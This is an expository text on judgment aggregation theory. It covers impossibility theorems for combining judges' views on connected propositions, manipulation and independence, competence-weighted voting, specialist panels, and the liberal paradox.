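Only the rule in which judge 1 picks one of two sets is new. The court returns {p, q, d} if judge 1 accepts d, and {not-p, not-q, not-d} otherwise. Judge 1 is not a dictator, because the court returns {not-p, not-q, not-d} when judge 1 submits {p, not-q, not-d}. This combination is possible only if the agenda has at least three rational judgment sets. If the judges decide only whether there was a contract, a rule that cannot reach both answers always gives the same one, so it is anonymous. Three judges with a single issue therefore have six possible combinations.

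The median rule with a fixed ranking to break ties satisfies all four properties on every agenda, as long as there are at least two members and two rational judgment sets. Its anonymity guarantees non-dictatorship, and its set unanimity guarantees non-imposition. The four properties are therefore compatible with one another, but conflicts arise when a group also requires independence.

### Equal treatment of members and propositions

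The median rule violates independence. Suppose the court's ranking puts {p, q, d} first. In the standard profile, only judge 1 accepts d, and the court returns {p, q, d}. If judge 3 switches to {p, not-q, not-d}, judge 1 is still the only one who accepts d, but the court returns {p, not-q, not-d} and rejects liability.

List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 uses *systematicity*, which combines independence with equal treatment of all propositions. If the members who accept one proposition in one profile are exactly those who accept another proposition in a second profile, the group must accept both or neither. List and Pettit showed that no resolute rule with universal domain and rational results is both systematic and anonymous on an agenda like the court's. For three judges, the standard profile is enough to prove it:

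1. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and judges 2 and 3 accept not-d. Each of these propositions has two supporters.
2. By systematicity and anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and it matters in the same way for every proposition. The court therefore accepts all three propositions or rejects all three.
3. If it accepts them, it finds a contract and a breach but no liability. If it rejects them, it finds neither a contract nor a breach but holds the defendant liable. The doctrine forbids both.

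The argument extends to any larger group. With an odd number n of judges, let (n − 1)/2 accept everything, one accept only p, one accept only q, and the rest reject everything. Then p, q and not-d each have (n + 1)/2 supporters. With an even number, half the judges can accept p and the other half not-p, and the court must then accept both or neither. As List and Puppe report, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved a stronger version that replaces anonymity with non-dictatorship.

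### Seven independent rules for the court

Systematicity requires the same support for "liable" as for "not liable", but a court may have good reason to make one harder to reach than the other. The court can avoid the impossibility result by giving up equal treatment of propositions while keeping independence.

Under the one quota rule that always gives the court rational results, it accepts each of p, q and d only when every judge does. This rule satisfies all four properties and independence. In the standard profile, however, the court finds neither a contract nor a breach, although two of the three judges accept each.

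We can see from the winning coalitions, the groups that can get a proposition accepted on their own, that there are few alternatives. If a resolute rule with rational results satisfies independence and set unanimity, it also satisfies issue unanimity.

1. If all the judges accept q, so does the court. Each judge then accepts d exactly when accepting p, and so must the court. The same coalitions therefore win for d as for p, and by the same argument for q.
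2. If coalition A accepts p and coalition B accepts q, the judges who accept d are those in both. The court must accept d exactly when it accepts p and q, so the overlap of A and B wins exactly when A and B both win.
3. The overlap of all the winning coalitions, M, is therefore winning, and so is every coalition that contains it. M has at least one member, because the court rejects whatever all the judges reject.

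The court thus accepts p, q or d exactly when everyone in M does. Three judges can form seven non-empty coalitions, so there are seven such rules. Three are dictatorships, three require a particular pair to agree, and one, the only anonymous rule, requires all three judges to agree. All seven are oligarchies with the default answer "no". *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2012) identifies every agenda on which independence and set unanimity leave only oligarchies.

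### When only dictatorships are left

On some agendas, independence excludes even the oligarchies with more than one member. Whether this happens depends on how one answer can force another.

A proposition r *conditionally entails* s if r and a set Y of other propositions on the agenda together entail s, where Y is consistent with r and also with not-s. In the court case, p conditionally entails d, because anyone who accepts p and q must accept d, but q alone does not settle whether d is true.

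If p conditionally entails q, any coalition that is winning for p is also winning for q. Suppose coalition C is winning for p, and p entails q given Y. Let everyone accept Y, and let the members of C accept both p and q while everyone else rejects both. The group accepts Y by issue unanimity, and it accepts p because C is winning for p. It must then accept q, although only the members of C accept it. By independence, C is winning for q in general.

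An agenda is *totally blocked*, or path-connected, if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including from p to not-p. The same coalitions then win for every proposition. An agenda is *even-number negatable* if it has a minimal contradiction that becomes consistent when two of its propositions are negated.

The central theorem applies to groups of at least three members and finite agendas with no tautologies or contradictions. If the agenda is totally blocked and even-number negatable, dictatorships are the only resolute rules that satisfy universal domain, rationality, independence and issue unanimity. On every other agenda, some non-dictatorial rule also satisfies these conditions. Dietrich and List proved the first half in 2007, and Dokow and Holzman published a proof of both halves in 2010. The agenda for ranking three or more options is totally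 blocked and even-number negatable, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings is a special case.

The court's agenda is even-number negatable, because replacing p and q with their negations makes {p, q, not-d} consistent. But it isn't totally blocked. A judge who rejects p must reject d, and a judge who rejects d but accepts q must reject p. No rejection forces a judge to accept p, q or d, so chains of these implications can lead from acceptance to rejection but not from rejection to acceptance.

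The court could no longer avoid dictatorship if the judges also voted on the doctrine itself, as members can in Dietrich and List's tenure committee example. Suppose two judges reject the contract and accept the breach and the doctrine, so they reject liability. The third accepts the contract and the breach but rejects both the doctrine and liability. If every "yes" needs all three judges, the court accepts only the breach. It then rejects the doctrine even though its answers on the other three issues fit the doctrine, which is a contradiction in standard propositional logic. With the doctrine as an issue, the agenda meets both conditions of the theorem, and only dictatorships are left.

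The theorem needs even-number negatability, as the agenda with the issues p, q and "p if and only if q" shows. This agenda is totally blocked, but a group of three can use a non-dictatorial rule that accepts each proposition exactly when an odd number of members accept it. For example, if one member accepts all three propositions, another accepts only p and the third accepts only q, the group rejects p and q and accepts "p if and only if q", which is consistent. The rule is independent, anonymous and unanimous, but not monotonic. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe had already shown that if the rule must also be monotonic, any totally blocked agenda allows only dictatorships.

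### Anonymity, vetoes and equal treatment of "yes" and "no"

Some agendas allow non-dictatorial rules but no anonymous ones. Dietrich and List call an agenda *blocked* if, for at least one proposition p, chains of conditional entailments lead from p to not-p and back. They prove that a group with an even number of members has a rule satisfying independence, set unanimity and anonymity if and only if the agenda is not blocked. No such rule exists on a blocked agenda because the same coalitions win for p and for not-p, so an anonymous rule must accept both or neither when the members split evenly. A group with an odd number of members cannot split evenly, and the exact condition for the existence of a rule is much more complicated.

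Dietrich and List also study rules under which, if all members but one submit the same judgment set, that set must be the result. No independent rule can guarantee this if two propositions that are not equivalent conditionally entail each other, directly or through chains. In the court case, p and d are such a pair. The seven rules for three judges confirm this, because each member of M can block a finding that all the others support. On agendas without such a pair, an independent rule can provide the guarantee for large enough groups, which must have more members than the largest minimal contradiction has propositions.

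Which combinations are possible can depend on the meaning of "if". For the cabinet, a is the claim that emissions cause warming and b the claim that the country should reduce them. Propositional logic makes "if a then b" true whenever a is false, which gives the cabinet's agenda the same structure as the court's. In everyday speech, a minister could reject a and also deny that warming would be a reason to act. List and Puppe describe a rule that works on this everyday reading. The cabinet decides b by majority, but a and "if a then b" each need at least three quarters of the votes. If both pass, at least half the ministers accept both and therefore b. With an odd number of ministers, at least half is a majority.

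The rule that requires every judge's agreement also ignores some of what the judges agree on. In the standard profile, every judge believes that there was a contract or a breach, or both, but the court finds neither. The proposition "p or q" is not on the agenda, so this doesn't violate issue unanimity. Dietrich and List show that if a group must also respect shared judgments that at least one of two propositions is true, dictatorships are the only independent rules on any agenda with a minimal contradiction of three or more propositions.

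The rule also treats "yes" and "no" differently, since one judge is enough to reject a proposition but not to accept it. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) call a rule *unbiased* if it applies the same standard to each proposition and its negation. An unbiased rule may still use different standards for different issues. For example, it could decide the contract by majority vote and the breach by a vote of two named judges and the chair. With universal domain and rational results, unbiasedness implies independence. Dietrich and List prove that no anonymous rule is unbiased on an agenda with a minimal contradiction of at least three propositions that can be made consistent by negating an even number of them. This covers nearly all the standard examples, including the court, and the proof doesn't need unanimity.

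In a revised version of the paper, Dietrich and List replace anonymity with set unanimity and find that only dictatorships are unbiased. This result also requires an agenda that does not split into two logically unrelated parts. Otherwise, one member could decide everything in one part and another member could decide everything in the other.

### Independence and honest voting

Without independence, members can sometimes secure the outcome they want on one issue by misreporting their views on another. In the standard profile, the defendant is liable under premise-based majority, although judge 3 rejects liability because he thinks there was a breach but no contract. If judge 3 falsely denies the breach, it no longer has a majority and the claim fails. The median rule can be manipulated in the same way if its tie-breaking ranking puts {p, q, d} first.

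Dietrich and List call a rule *manipulable* if a member who disagrees with the group's answer on some proposition can change it to match their own by submitting a different judgment set. They prove that a rule with universal domain is not manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic.

If a rule is independent and monotonic, a member who disagrees with the group on p cannot change the group's answer on p by misreporting. If the false report keeps the member's answer on p the same, the group's answer on p also stays the same, by independence. If the report changes the member's answer on p, it adds support to the group's existing answer, which therefore stands, by monotonicity. Conversely, suppose a rule is not independent, so that a change in one member's answers on other issues can alter the group's answer on p. The member's own answer on p stays the same, so it must differ from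 the group's either before or after the change. A member who sincerely held the judgment set that produces this disagreement could remove it by submitting the other set.

Together with the results on independence, this implies that on a path-connected agenda, dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy universal domain, rationality and propositionwise responsiveness and cannot be manipulated. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar theorem for elections. The court's agenda is not path-connected, and the rule that requires every judge's agreement cannot be manipulated there.

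A judge who can manipulate the outcome may have no reason to do so. Judge 3's manipulation produces what that judge considers the right verdict but the wrong finding on the breach. A judge who cares only about the premises has no reason to lie under premise-based majority. But if all the judges care only about the verdict, judges 2 and 3 do best to reject both premises, and the claim fails, as it would in a direct vote on liability. Dietrich and List prove that the two procedures lead to the same verdicts in equilibrium when members care only about outcomes. This weakens the case for premise-based voting as a way to make a court's verdict follow from its reasons, at least where judges know one another's views and have a stake in the result.

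### Rankings, estimates and categories

The court's result differs from judge 3's sincere views on two issues both before and after the lie, so a judge who only counts disagreements gains nothing. This suggests a weaker requirement, that no member can ever reduce their number of disagreements with the group by misreporting their views. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, applies this requirement to groups that combine rankings, where each pair of options is an issue.

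The Kemeny rule, which is the median rule for rankings, meets this requirement with up to three options but not with four. Suppose five voters submit the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny rule returns dabc, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs of options. If that voter reports cbda instead of bcda, the rule returns cdab, which differs from the voter's true ranking on only three pairs.

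Lederer proves that no anonymous rule that respects unanimous preferences between two options meets the requirement when there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer program proved the smallest cases. For two voters and five options, it turned the conditions into a logical formula with nearly 60 million clauses and showed in less than a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. A proof assistant then verified the whole theorem.

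The impossibility result depends on anonymity, because researchers have found non-dictatorial rules that meet the remaining conditions. It also depends on the number of voters, because suitable anonymous rules exist for four options with three or five voters.

The conflict also arises for questions with numerical answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) consider three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

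| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Averages fail as well. Dietrich and List prove that whenever a constraint connects at least three questions in this irreducible way, no rule with universal domain and consistent results satisfies all of the following:

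- **Anonymity.**
- **Independence.**
- **Pairwise neutrality.** If the group divides between two sets of answers and one of them wins with the support of some coalition, the other would also win with that coalition's support.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity.** The result stays the same if a member adopts it as their own view.

The rule that requires every judge's agreement doesn't contradict this theorem because it violates pairwise neutrality. If some judges accept everything and the rest reject everything, one judge is enough for rejection but not for acceptance. Dietrich and List also show that a rule must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity to be immune to manipulation, so a group that insists on the other conditions can't rule out strategic voting.

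In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) ask how little content an agenda needs for dictatorship to become unavoidable again. Their agendas are only about what must be true. In modal logic, "necessarily p" holds in a situation if p holds in every situation accessible from it. One of their agendas contains only "necessarily p", "necessarily necessarily p" and so on, with the situations arranged in a ring.

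In a small case covered by Nagai and Ono's theorem, there are four situations, and the agenda reduces to four propositions, each of which states that p holds in two neighbouring situations. Anyone who accepts that p holds in situations 1 and 2, and also in 3 and 4, must accept the other two propositions. Nagai and Ono prove that dictatorships are the only rules on such agendas that satisfy issue unanimity and treat each proposition and its negation alike. At least in the small case, this result depends on the equal treatment of negations. Without that condition, the group could use the rule of accepting a proposition only when everyone accepts it, and its judgments would always be consistent.

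A group can also avoid dictatorship if it may give answers that its members are not allowed to give. Suppose each resident sorts project proposals into three or more categories, putting each proposal in exactly one category and leaving no category empty. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved that if the group's classification must meet the same requirements, only dictatorships satisfy both independence and unanimity. In *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026) let the group put a proposal in several categories. If some residents classify an urban-greening project under biodiversity and others under climate, the group can list it under both.

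Anonymity then becomes possible. Fioravanti and colleagues keep independence and require every category the group assigns to have a supporter whose report alone is enough to secure it. The only anonymous rule that meets these conditions accepts every category that anyone proposes. This is the reverse of the court's rule, under which a single "no" is enough to reject.

### Which condition should give way

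Dietrich and List's 2012 paper ends with three ways to avoid the impossibility. A group can relax universal domain or the requirement that its results be rational, give up independence, or replace yes-or-no judgments with richer ones such as probabilities.

Relaxing universal domain helps only if the members' opinions fit the required pattern. Relaxing rationality usually means leaving issues open. Dietrich and List note that if every proposition needs the same number of votes to be accepted, the results are always consistent exactly when this number exceeds n − n/z, where n is the number of members and z is the size of the largest minimal contradiction. For the court, z is 3, so nine judges would need seven votes for each finding, positive or negative, and a 6–3 vote would leave the issue open. This may suit a panel that publishes only its firm conclusions, but not a court, which has to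 decide the case.

Giving up anonymity achieves little on the agendas where the properties conflict most, because only dictatorships satisfy independence and issue unanimity on those agendas. Set unanimity is even harder to give up, since a group without it may overrule its members when they agree about everything. The remaining option is to give up independence, but its defenders point out that committees and referendums normally settle each question by a vote on that question, and that independence protects the group from strategic voting and manipulation by whoever sets the agenda.

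Against this, *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) gives an example in which independence seems plainly wrong. In jury terms, six jurors assess a witness's five statements and also decide whether at least one of them is false. At first, all six think that at least one is false, and each doubts exactly one. Jurors 5 and 6 doubt the first statement, while jurors 1 to 4 each doubt a different one of the rest. The first statement therefore has four supporters and each of the others has five. Since the jury must reject one of them, the first is the natural choice.

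Now suppose jurors 1 to 4 believe all five statements, while jurors 5 and 6 believe none. A majority accepts every statement, and these answers are consistent, so the jury should accept them all. The same four jurors support the first statement in both cases, yet the jury has good reason to reject it in one and accept it in the other. Everaere and colleagues use the example to object to systematicity, but since it concerns a single proposition, it counts equally against independence. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List similarly question why a group's estimate of GDP should ignore its members' estimates of productivity and employment.

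For most groups, independence is therefore the best condition to relax. A member's answers to connected questions are evidence about one another, and a rule that ignores this evidence either produces contradictory judgments or avoids them by favouring one member or one kind of answer. Strategic voting is a risk, but its size depends on what members want and what they know about one another. If that risk is high and a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no", requiring everyone's agreement may still be the better rule. Otherwise, a group can require independence only for logically unconnected premises, as premise-based majority does, or give it up and use the median rule.

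## The case against anonymity: giving better judges more weight

The median rule and premise-based majority both ignore who submitted which answers, and Slavkovik doubts that a good rule always should. If the members are experts, but some judge better than others, and the group wants the better judges to have more influence on the result, its rule should not be anonymous. Slavkovik has no such reservation about the other three basic properties. She also remarks that theorists rarely discuss or design non-anonymous rules.

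The objection assumes that there is a correct answer, so it applies to judgments and not to preferences. Slavkovik argues that everyone's preferences should count equally, but that on a question of fact, the number of members who agree with the result matters less than the probability that it is true. Dietrich and List also assume that each issue has a correct answer when they study accuracy in their 2026 paper, though they grant that the answer is often hard to know.

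The objection also depends on measuring how well each member judges. A member's *competence* is the probability that their answer to an issue is correct. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider the complaint that nobody can define or measure competence. They reply that some forecasters have a track record, for instance in predicting whether the price of gold will rise or fall the next day. Where there is no record, the members can rate one another.

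### The best weights for one issue

Suppose a group has to answer a single yes-or-no question, and three things are true:

- Before the vote, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct.
- The members err independently, so one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.
- The group knows each member's competence c, which is the same whichever answer is correct.

The most accurate rule then follows from a short calculation.

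1. If "yes" is correct, the probability of the votes actually cast is the product of c for everyone who voted "yes" and 1 − c for everyone who voted "no".
2. If "no" is correct, the two groups change places: the product has 1 − c for the "yes" voters and c for the "no" voters.
3. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that "yes" is correct. Each "yes" voter multiplies these odds by c/(1 − c), and each "no" voter divides them by c/(1 − c).
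4. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. "Yes" is more likely to be correct exactly when the sum of log(c/(1 − c)) over the "yes" voters is greater than the sum over the "no" voters.

No rule is right more often than one that picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each member's vote has weight log(c/(1 − c)), the *log-odds* of their competence c. Shapley and Grofman credit the result to a 1979 note by Shapley and a 1982 paper by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush.

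With natural logarithms, competences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. A member who is right 90% of the time therefore counts as much as five or six members who are right 60% of the time. A member who is right half the time does no better than chance and has a weight of zero.

A member's weight depends only on their competence, so it stays the same whoever else joins the group. Shapley and Grofman find this "quite counterintuitive". How often the member's vote decides the result, however, does depend on the other members.

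### Two experts and three others

Shapley and Grofman give the example of five voters with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The two experts have log-odds of 2.20 each, and the other three have a combined 1.22, so the experts decide the outcome whenever they agree. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the other three decide by majority.

A majority of the three less competent voters is correct with probability 0.648. The table uses this figure to compare the weighted vote with a simple majority of all five voters.

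| Experts who are right | Probability | Chance that a simple majority is right | Chance that the weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.936 | 1 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0 |
| Overall | | 0.877 | 0.927 |

Simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than a single expert, who is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It improves on a single expert by using the less competent voters only to break ties between the experts.

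Simple majority and the weighted vote give different answers only when both experts are on one side and all three other voters are on the other. This happens in 5.4% of cases, and the experts are then right 24 times out of 25.

The group doesn't need to calculate logarithms to use this rule, because the result depends only on which sets of voters can win together. Weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 always give the same result, since two agreeing experts have four of the seven votes, and one expert needs two of the three weaker voters to reach four. Weights of 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 also give the same result, although the second expert's weight is much closer to those of the weaker voters than to the first expert's.

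The rule is not anonymous. Suppose both experts vote "yes" and the others vote "no", so "yes" wins. If one expert and one of the others swap votes, the experts disagree, two of the other three still vote "no", and "no" wins.

### When one expert should decide

One member should decide alone if their odds of being right, c/(1 − c), are greater than the product of everyone else's odds, or equivalently, if their log-odds are greater than the sum of everyone else's.

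If three voters have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, their odds of being right are about 1.22, 1.5 and 2.33. The first two odds multiply to 1.83, which is less than the third, so the third voter should decide alone. That voter is right 70% of the time, while simple majority is right 67%. Simple majority becomes the best rule once the first voter's competence passes about 0.61. At 0.65, for example, the first two odds multiply to 2.79, and simple majority is right 72% of the time. The most accurate rule can therefore be anonymous even when all the voters differ in competence.

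Larger groups can also do best by following one person. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, give the example of five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The log-odds rule gives the last expert a weight of 2.20 and the other four a combined weight of 2.06, which makes the last expert a dictator. The rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for simple majority. Adding a sixth expert with a competence of 0.6 would end the dictatorship, since the other five could outvote the best one if they all agreed, but it would raise accuracy only to 90.2%.

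Pursuing accuracy can thus conflict with non-dictatorship as well as anonymity. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) presents a single theorem that covers the "democratic simple majority rule", the "elitist expert rule", the weighted rules in between, and rules biased towards one answer.

Such a bias is appropriate when one answer is more likely than the other before anyone votes. The members' weights stay the same, but the less likely answer needs more than half the total weight. If "yes" has only a 10% chance of being correct before the vote, the effect is the same as an extra "no" vote from an expert with a competence of 0.9. Three voters with competences of 0.6 cannot outweigh that vote, because even if all three say "yes", the chance that they are right is only 27%. The most accurate rule is therefore to answer "no" whatever they say. This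 constant rule violates both set unanimity and non-imposition.

Set unanimity can also fail when a member is wrong more often than right. A competence of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, so the member's "yes" counts as evidence for "no". If three members have competences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and all say "yes", the best answer is "no", which has a 78% chance of being correct. Abramowitz and Mattei consider negative weights unnatural in voting, since members who knew their weight was negative might reverse their votes. They also study rules that replace every negative weight with zero. Such a rule ignores the unreliable members and follows a unanimous group as long as at least one member's competence is above 0.5.

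### Weights for connected issues

The results of weighted votes on separate issues can contradict one another, as in the standard profile when the three judges have equal weights. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List argues that nobody would call an expert panel or a court wise if it could not give at least minimally coherent judgments, even if it were accurate on some of the issues. A rule that gives judges weights must therefore always return a rational judgment set.

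The median rule is the obvious candidate. Slavkovik and Jamroga, in *Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation of Three-Valued Judgments with Weights*, multiply each member's disagreements with a candidate set J by that member's weight. The rule returns every rational J that minimises

w1 × H(J, J1) + w2 × H(J, J2) + ... + wn × H(J, Jn).

Slavkovik and Jamroga suggest basing members' weights on their reputations. A reputation r between 0 and 1 gives a weight of 1 + r, so the most respected member counts at most twice as much as the least respected. This range is wide enough for the two experts and three others, where weights of 2 and 1 are optimal, but too narrow for most cases where one expert should decide.

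The weighted median rule keeps set unanimity as long as all the weights are positive, because a unanimous judgment set still has a total of zero and every other set has more. Non-imposition follows. Non-dictatorship holds exactly when nobody has more than half the total weight:

- Suppose member i has more than half. Replacing i's set with one that differs from it on h issues adds h disagreements with i and removes at most h with each other member. The weighted total rises, so i's set always wins alone.
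- Suppose i has half or less. If all the others submit one and the same set, different from i's, the total for their set is no higher than the total for i's. So i's set is not the sole result.

However, the median rule does not treat evidence the way the log-odds rule does. Suppose five judges hear a contract case. Two are experts with a competence of 0.9 on each premise, and the other three have a competence of 0.6. The premises are independent, each has a prior probability of 0.5, and the judges base their verdicts on their views of the premises. One expert accepts only that there was a contract, and the other accepts only that there was a breach. Two of the other judges accept both premises and the conclusion, and the last rejects all three.

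The experts disagree on both premises, so their votes cancel out, and the other three support each premise by two to one. Each premise therefore has a 60% chance of being true. The weighted disagreements in the table use weights of 2 for the experts and 1 for the others.

| Candidate result | Weighted disagreements | Chance that every answer is correct | Average number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
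| {p, q, d} | 11 | 36% | 1.56 |
| {p, not-q, not-d} | 9 | 24% | 1.64 |
| {not-p, q, not-d} | 9 | 24% | 1.64 |
| {not-p, not-q, not-d} | 10 | 16% | 1.44 |

The best result depends on what the court wants. If it wants all its answers to be correct, it should choose {p, q, d}, which is the result of a weighted majority vote on each premise. If it cares only about the verdict, it should reject liability, which has a 64% chance of being correct. If it wants as many correct answers as possible on average, it should choose one of the two sets that accept only one premise, which are the sets the weighted median rule returns.

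The median rule does not always agree with the third aim. If three judges with competences of 0.9 submit the standard profile, {p, q, d} is the best choice by all three standards and has an 81% chance of being entirely correct. The median rule still returns a three-way tie, because it counts the judges' verdicts as further evidence even though they add no information beyond the judges' views on the premises. Slavkovik cites experiments with robots in which the premise-based procedure did better than the median rule when the premises were simple propositions.

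### Specialists

A member may judge one issue well and another badly. In an example from Slavkovik and Jamroga, a company team of a design engineer, a production manager, a purchasing agent and the machine's future operator has to decide whether to buy a production robot. The engineer may have no useful opinion on whether the robot is easy to operate, and the operator may know little about prices.

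One solution is to let members abstain, but then the group has to decide what an abstention means. If four people abstain, two say "yes" and one says "no", the group could say "yes", like most of those with an opinion, or abstain, like most of its members. Slavkovik and Jamroga also offer a version of their rule that gives each member a separate weight on each issue, so a member can have a weight of zero outside their own field. Even the member with the highest reputation has no veto, and a member is certain to overrule everyone else on an issue only if the others' weights on it are zero.

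Separate weights also solve the problem of the judges' verdicts. If the court gives every judge zero weight on liability and log-odds weights on the premises, the weighted median rule becomes a weighted majority vote on each premise, and the verdict follows from those votes and the doctrine.

Suppose three judges have these competences.

| | Contract (p) | Breach (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
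| Judge 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Judge 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the contract, judge 1 has a weight of 2.20 and the other judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so judge 1 decides. Judge 2 decides the breach for the same reason. The split-by-premise rule is therefore the most accurate way to settle the premises. It gets both premises right 81% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority vote on each premise and 54% for adopting judge 1's answers on everything.

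List has proposed a similar division of labour for larger groups. The group assigns each premise to a panel of specialists, who vote on it by majority, and derives the conclusion from the panels' answers. In the damages case, which has three premises, a court of nine judges could assign three judges to each. If all nine instead voted on every premise and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about a given premise 73% of the time. A panel of three can match this if its members are each right just over 66% of the time. If specialisation raises their competence to 80%, the panel is right 89.6% of the time. Letting the other six judges vote too, with log-odds weights, would raise this only to 90.3%.

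Panels need a clear division between premises and conclusions. Dietrich and List warn in their 2026 paper that there may be no such division in a complex system like the economy or the climate, where many variables affect one another.

A group that wants a different weight for each issue also has to find out which members know about each one. In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) proposes testing members before each vote. Members write multiple-choice questions about the topic and review one another's questions, then answer some that they neither wrote nor reviewed. A formula turns their scores into weights, within limits that bound each member's influence. Manfredi proves that when members differ in competence, giving more competent members more weight increases the average share of the weight behind the correct answer.

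A larger average share of the voting weight behind the correct answer doesn't always make the decision more accurate. If three voters have competences of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, giving all the weight to the best voter raises that average share from 65% to 70%, but lowers the chance of a correct decision from 72% under simple majority to 70%. Manfredi therefore supports the claim about accuracy with numerical comparisons for particular weights and distributions of competence, and does not claim to have proved it in general.

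The table shows when each of these rules satisfies the other three basic properties, assuming that competences are above 0.5 and that both answers to each question are equally likely beforehand.

| Rule | Non-dictatorship | Set unanimity and non-imposition |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds vote on one issue | unless one member has more than half the weight | yes |
| Weighted median rule | unless one member has more than half the weight | yes |
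| Weighted majority on each premise | unless one member has more than half the weight on every premise | yes |
| Separate panels for the premises | yes | yes |

Separate panels do best on these properties, since members of one panel have no vote on the other panels' premises. But the panel for a premise can consist of one person, who is then a dictator on that premise.

### When two authorities overrule everyone

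Giving specialists authority over separate issues can force a group to accept something that every member rejects. Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, describe an expert committee that considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold (p), whether there will be global warming (q), and whether q is true if p is (the conditional). Half the members are experts on p and the other half on the conditional, and the committee gives each half authority over its own subject. One member can represent each half.

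| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, authority on p | yes | no | no |
| Member 2, authority on "if p then q" | no | yes | no |
| Committee, following the authorities | yes | yes | must be yes |

Both members are consistent, and both reject q. But the committee takes p from member 1 and the conditional from member 2, and together these imply q.

The committee violates issue unanimity, which requires it to reject q because everyone does. It does not violate set unanimity, which applies only when the members give the same answers to every question, because these two members disagree about p and about the conditional. If they agreed on everything, the authorities' answers would come from the shared judgment set, and the committee could adopt the rest of that set too.

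The paradox gets its name from the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1970 found a similar conflict between personal liberty and unanimous preferences. In Dietrich and List's version, two people called Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read it, and would enjoy it more if Prude had to read it too. Prude wants neither of them to read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd is reading. Both therefore want Prude to read the book if Lewd does. If each decides for themselves whether to read it, Lewd does and Prude doesn't, which goes against the one thing they both want.

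The conflict doesn't depend on the details of these stories. Dietrich and List call two propositions *conditionally dependent* if accepting or rejecting one of them in a certain way clashes with a certain answer on the other, given some further set of propositions Y that is consistent with either answer alone. In the committee's case, Y contains only not-q, which is consistent with p and with the conditional but not with both. An agenda is *connected* if every two of its propositions are conditionally dependent. On a connected agenda, no rule with universal domain and consistent results can give two members authority over one issue each and also satisfy issue unanimity. The proof builds a profile like the committee's:

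1. Choose one answer on each authority's issue so that the two answers clash given Y.
2. Let each authority give the chosen answer on their own issue, and let every member accept everything in Y. Each member's set can be consistent, because nobody has to accept both of the clashing answers.
3. The group must accept one answer from each authority, and it must accept Y by issue unanimity. Its judgments are then inconsistent.

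The court's agenda is connected. For example, p and q are inconsistent given not-d. The court therefore cannot give one judge authority over the contract and another authority over the breach without sometimes overruling a unanimous verdict. Dietrich and List prove the same result for two panels with no members in common, even if each panel has authority only when all its members agree.

Authorities can also contradict each other directly. Suppose member 1 rejects p, while member 2 accepts p but rejects q and therefore the conditional. If the committee follows member 1 on p and member 2 on the conditional, it rejects both p and "if p then q". In propositional logic this is a contradiction, because the conditional is true whenever p is false. Dietrich and List show that a rule with universal domain and consistent results can respect everyone's authority exactly when no such clash is possible.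 The everyday reading of "if" removes this clash but not the paradox, since p and "if p then q" still imply q.

### Ways out of the paradox

The conflict disappears if at least one member defers to the others on the issues over which they have authority. If member 2 accepts member 1's view of p, member 2 must also accept q, so the committee no longer rejects q unanimously. In general, the group can adopt the whole judgment set of a member who defers. That set is consistent, agrees with every authority, and contains every judgment that all members share. Deference is reasonable for someone who knows that another member is the better judge, but a group cannot count on its members to defer.

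A member could instead suspend judgment on other people's subjects. Member 2 would then take no view on p and would also have to leave q open, because rejecting q while accepting the conditional would amount to rejecting p. Again, the members do not unanimously reject q. Dietrich and List prove that one such member is enough, provided the authorities cannot contradict each other directly. But this solution allows members' judgment sets to be incomplete, and the group's may be incomplete too.

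A group can keep universal domain and complete answers if it gives different members authority only over issues that are not conditionally dependent on each other. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own Robinson Crusoe island, and think such cases are rare. Any two of the court's issues are conditionally dependent.

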